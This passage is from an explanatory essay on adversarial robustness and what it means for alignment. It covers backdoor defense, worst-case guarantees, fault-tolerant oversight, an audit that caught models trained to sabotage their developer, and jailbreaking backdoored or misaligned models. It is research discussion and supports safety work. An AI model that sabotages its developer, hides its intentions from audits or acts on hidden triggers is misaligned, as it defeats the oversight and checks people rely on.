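Another way to relax the problem is to require the attacker's strategy to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this version in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). With unlimited computation, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With limited computation, defense is easier than learning, but impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, whose code reveals nothing useful about how they work. Large neural networks can probably represent such programs, though that doesn't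 mean ordinary training would produce one.

### A guarantee for every input

A guarantee that a model will never act catastrophically on any input is the most demanding of the four goals. Malicious users may search for an exception, and a misaligned model could itself look for situations where nobody is watching. Developers can't learn from the failure if the harm is irreversible.

Carlini had goals like this in mind when advising alignment researchers, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, not to choose "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". Anyone who did would also have to solve adversarial examples, and Carlini predicted they would lose. The talk's evidence was a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers. In 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising roughly linearly, on course to reach about 90% by the time of the talk, but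 progress then leveled off.

"Lose" is a strong word for a problem on which robust accuracy rose from 44% to almost 74%. The advice is still sound for a guarantee with no exceptions, because 74% would not meet it. But not every such guarantee requires solving the image problem. A robot that must act correctly on whatever its camera sees has to solve it. If the robot only has to avoid disaster, and stopping is always safe, it can stop whenever it is unsure, though it will then stop too often.

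The FAR.AI post relaxes the goal in a different way. It counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This definition allows attackers to trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. It even allows them to divert most of the system's resources for a while, as long as they do no permanent damage and eventually run out of tricks. Even by this lenient standard, the post gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. These were personal estimates from March 2023.

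Given those odds, the post favors fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved can be fooled. For example, developers could tell the main system as little as possible about its helpers, or use a helper only for a final check and never as a source of reward. Retries weaken a final check, and companies will adjust the training and try again rather than scrap an expensive model after one failure. If a check misses a dangerous model 5% of the time and developers submit 20 dangerous versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the misses are independent.

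In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested one such check, Anthropic's audit, on five models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the test provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that hides its intentions.

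### Errors with no optimizer behind them

Most mistakes that AI systems make, such as misremembering a date or writing a faulty line of code, involve no attacker or other process selecting inputs to cause them. Random testing works well for these mistakes. If 300,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, provided that future inputs resemble the tested ones. Such mistakes usually become rarer as models improve, and the history of broken defenses has almost no bearing on them.

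Carlini still recommends worst-case tests to people who don't expect an attacker. If someone tries hard to make a model deceive its users and fails, the model is unlikely to deceive them by chance. This recommendation is consistent with the advice to avoid worst-case problems, because a developer can use attacks to measure a model without aiming for perfect resistance.

But the inference works in only one direction, because a successful attack doesn't show that the same failure will happen by chance. Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, was far more accurate on images with strong random noise than on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it.

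Ordinary errors also become harmful once something selects for them. Suppose a planner estimates the value of 1,000 equally good plans, with normally distributed errors, and picks the plan with the highest estimate. On average, it overrates the chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations, although a typical estimate is off by less than one. Choosing the maximum has the same effect as a weak attack, even without an attacker. Training a policy on a reward model applies the same selection much more strongly.

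### Whether fragile perception says anything about goals

Salvatore and colleagues found that an ordinary network confidently classifies a vast set of noise pictures as cats. They call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". A robust classifier has to agree with people across an exponentially large space of pictures, while an aligned AI system has to do what people want across an even larger space of pictures and texts. Salvatore and colleagues therefore expect alignment to be harder.

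Others doubt that pixel-level fragility reveals much about a system's goals. A person fooled by an optical illusion still has the same values. An image classifier also answers after a single look, whereas a system that pursues goals over time can look again and notice that something is wrong. This is a fair objection to treating every image that fools a classifier as a case of misalignment. It is less convincing when the goal itself comes from a fragile network, as with a learned reward model. Extra deliberation isn't a dependable fix either, since KataGo still lost most of its games after searching 10 million nodes.

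Fragility might even help the people overseeing AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* focuses mainly on helper systems and acknowledges that an aligned main system wouldn't necessarily be dangerous just because someone could fool it. If the main system is misaligned, investigators could exploit its weaknesses, for example by using adversarial prompts to make it reveal that it has broken into a server. Criminals could exploit the same weaknesses, though, and the advantage may not last, because a sufficiently capable system could make itself more robust.

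The results from Hughes and colleagues give this idea mixed support. Their gradient searches made backdoored models misbehave without revealing the trigger. But poisoning also made the models unusually easy to jailbreak, which could alert an auditor to tampering even if the trigger stayed hidden.
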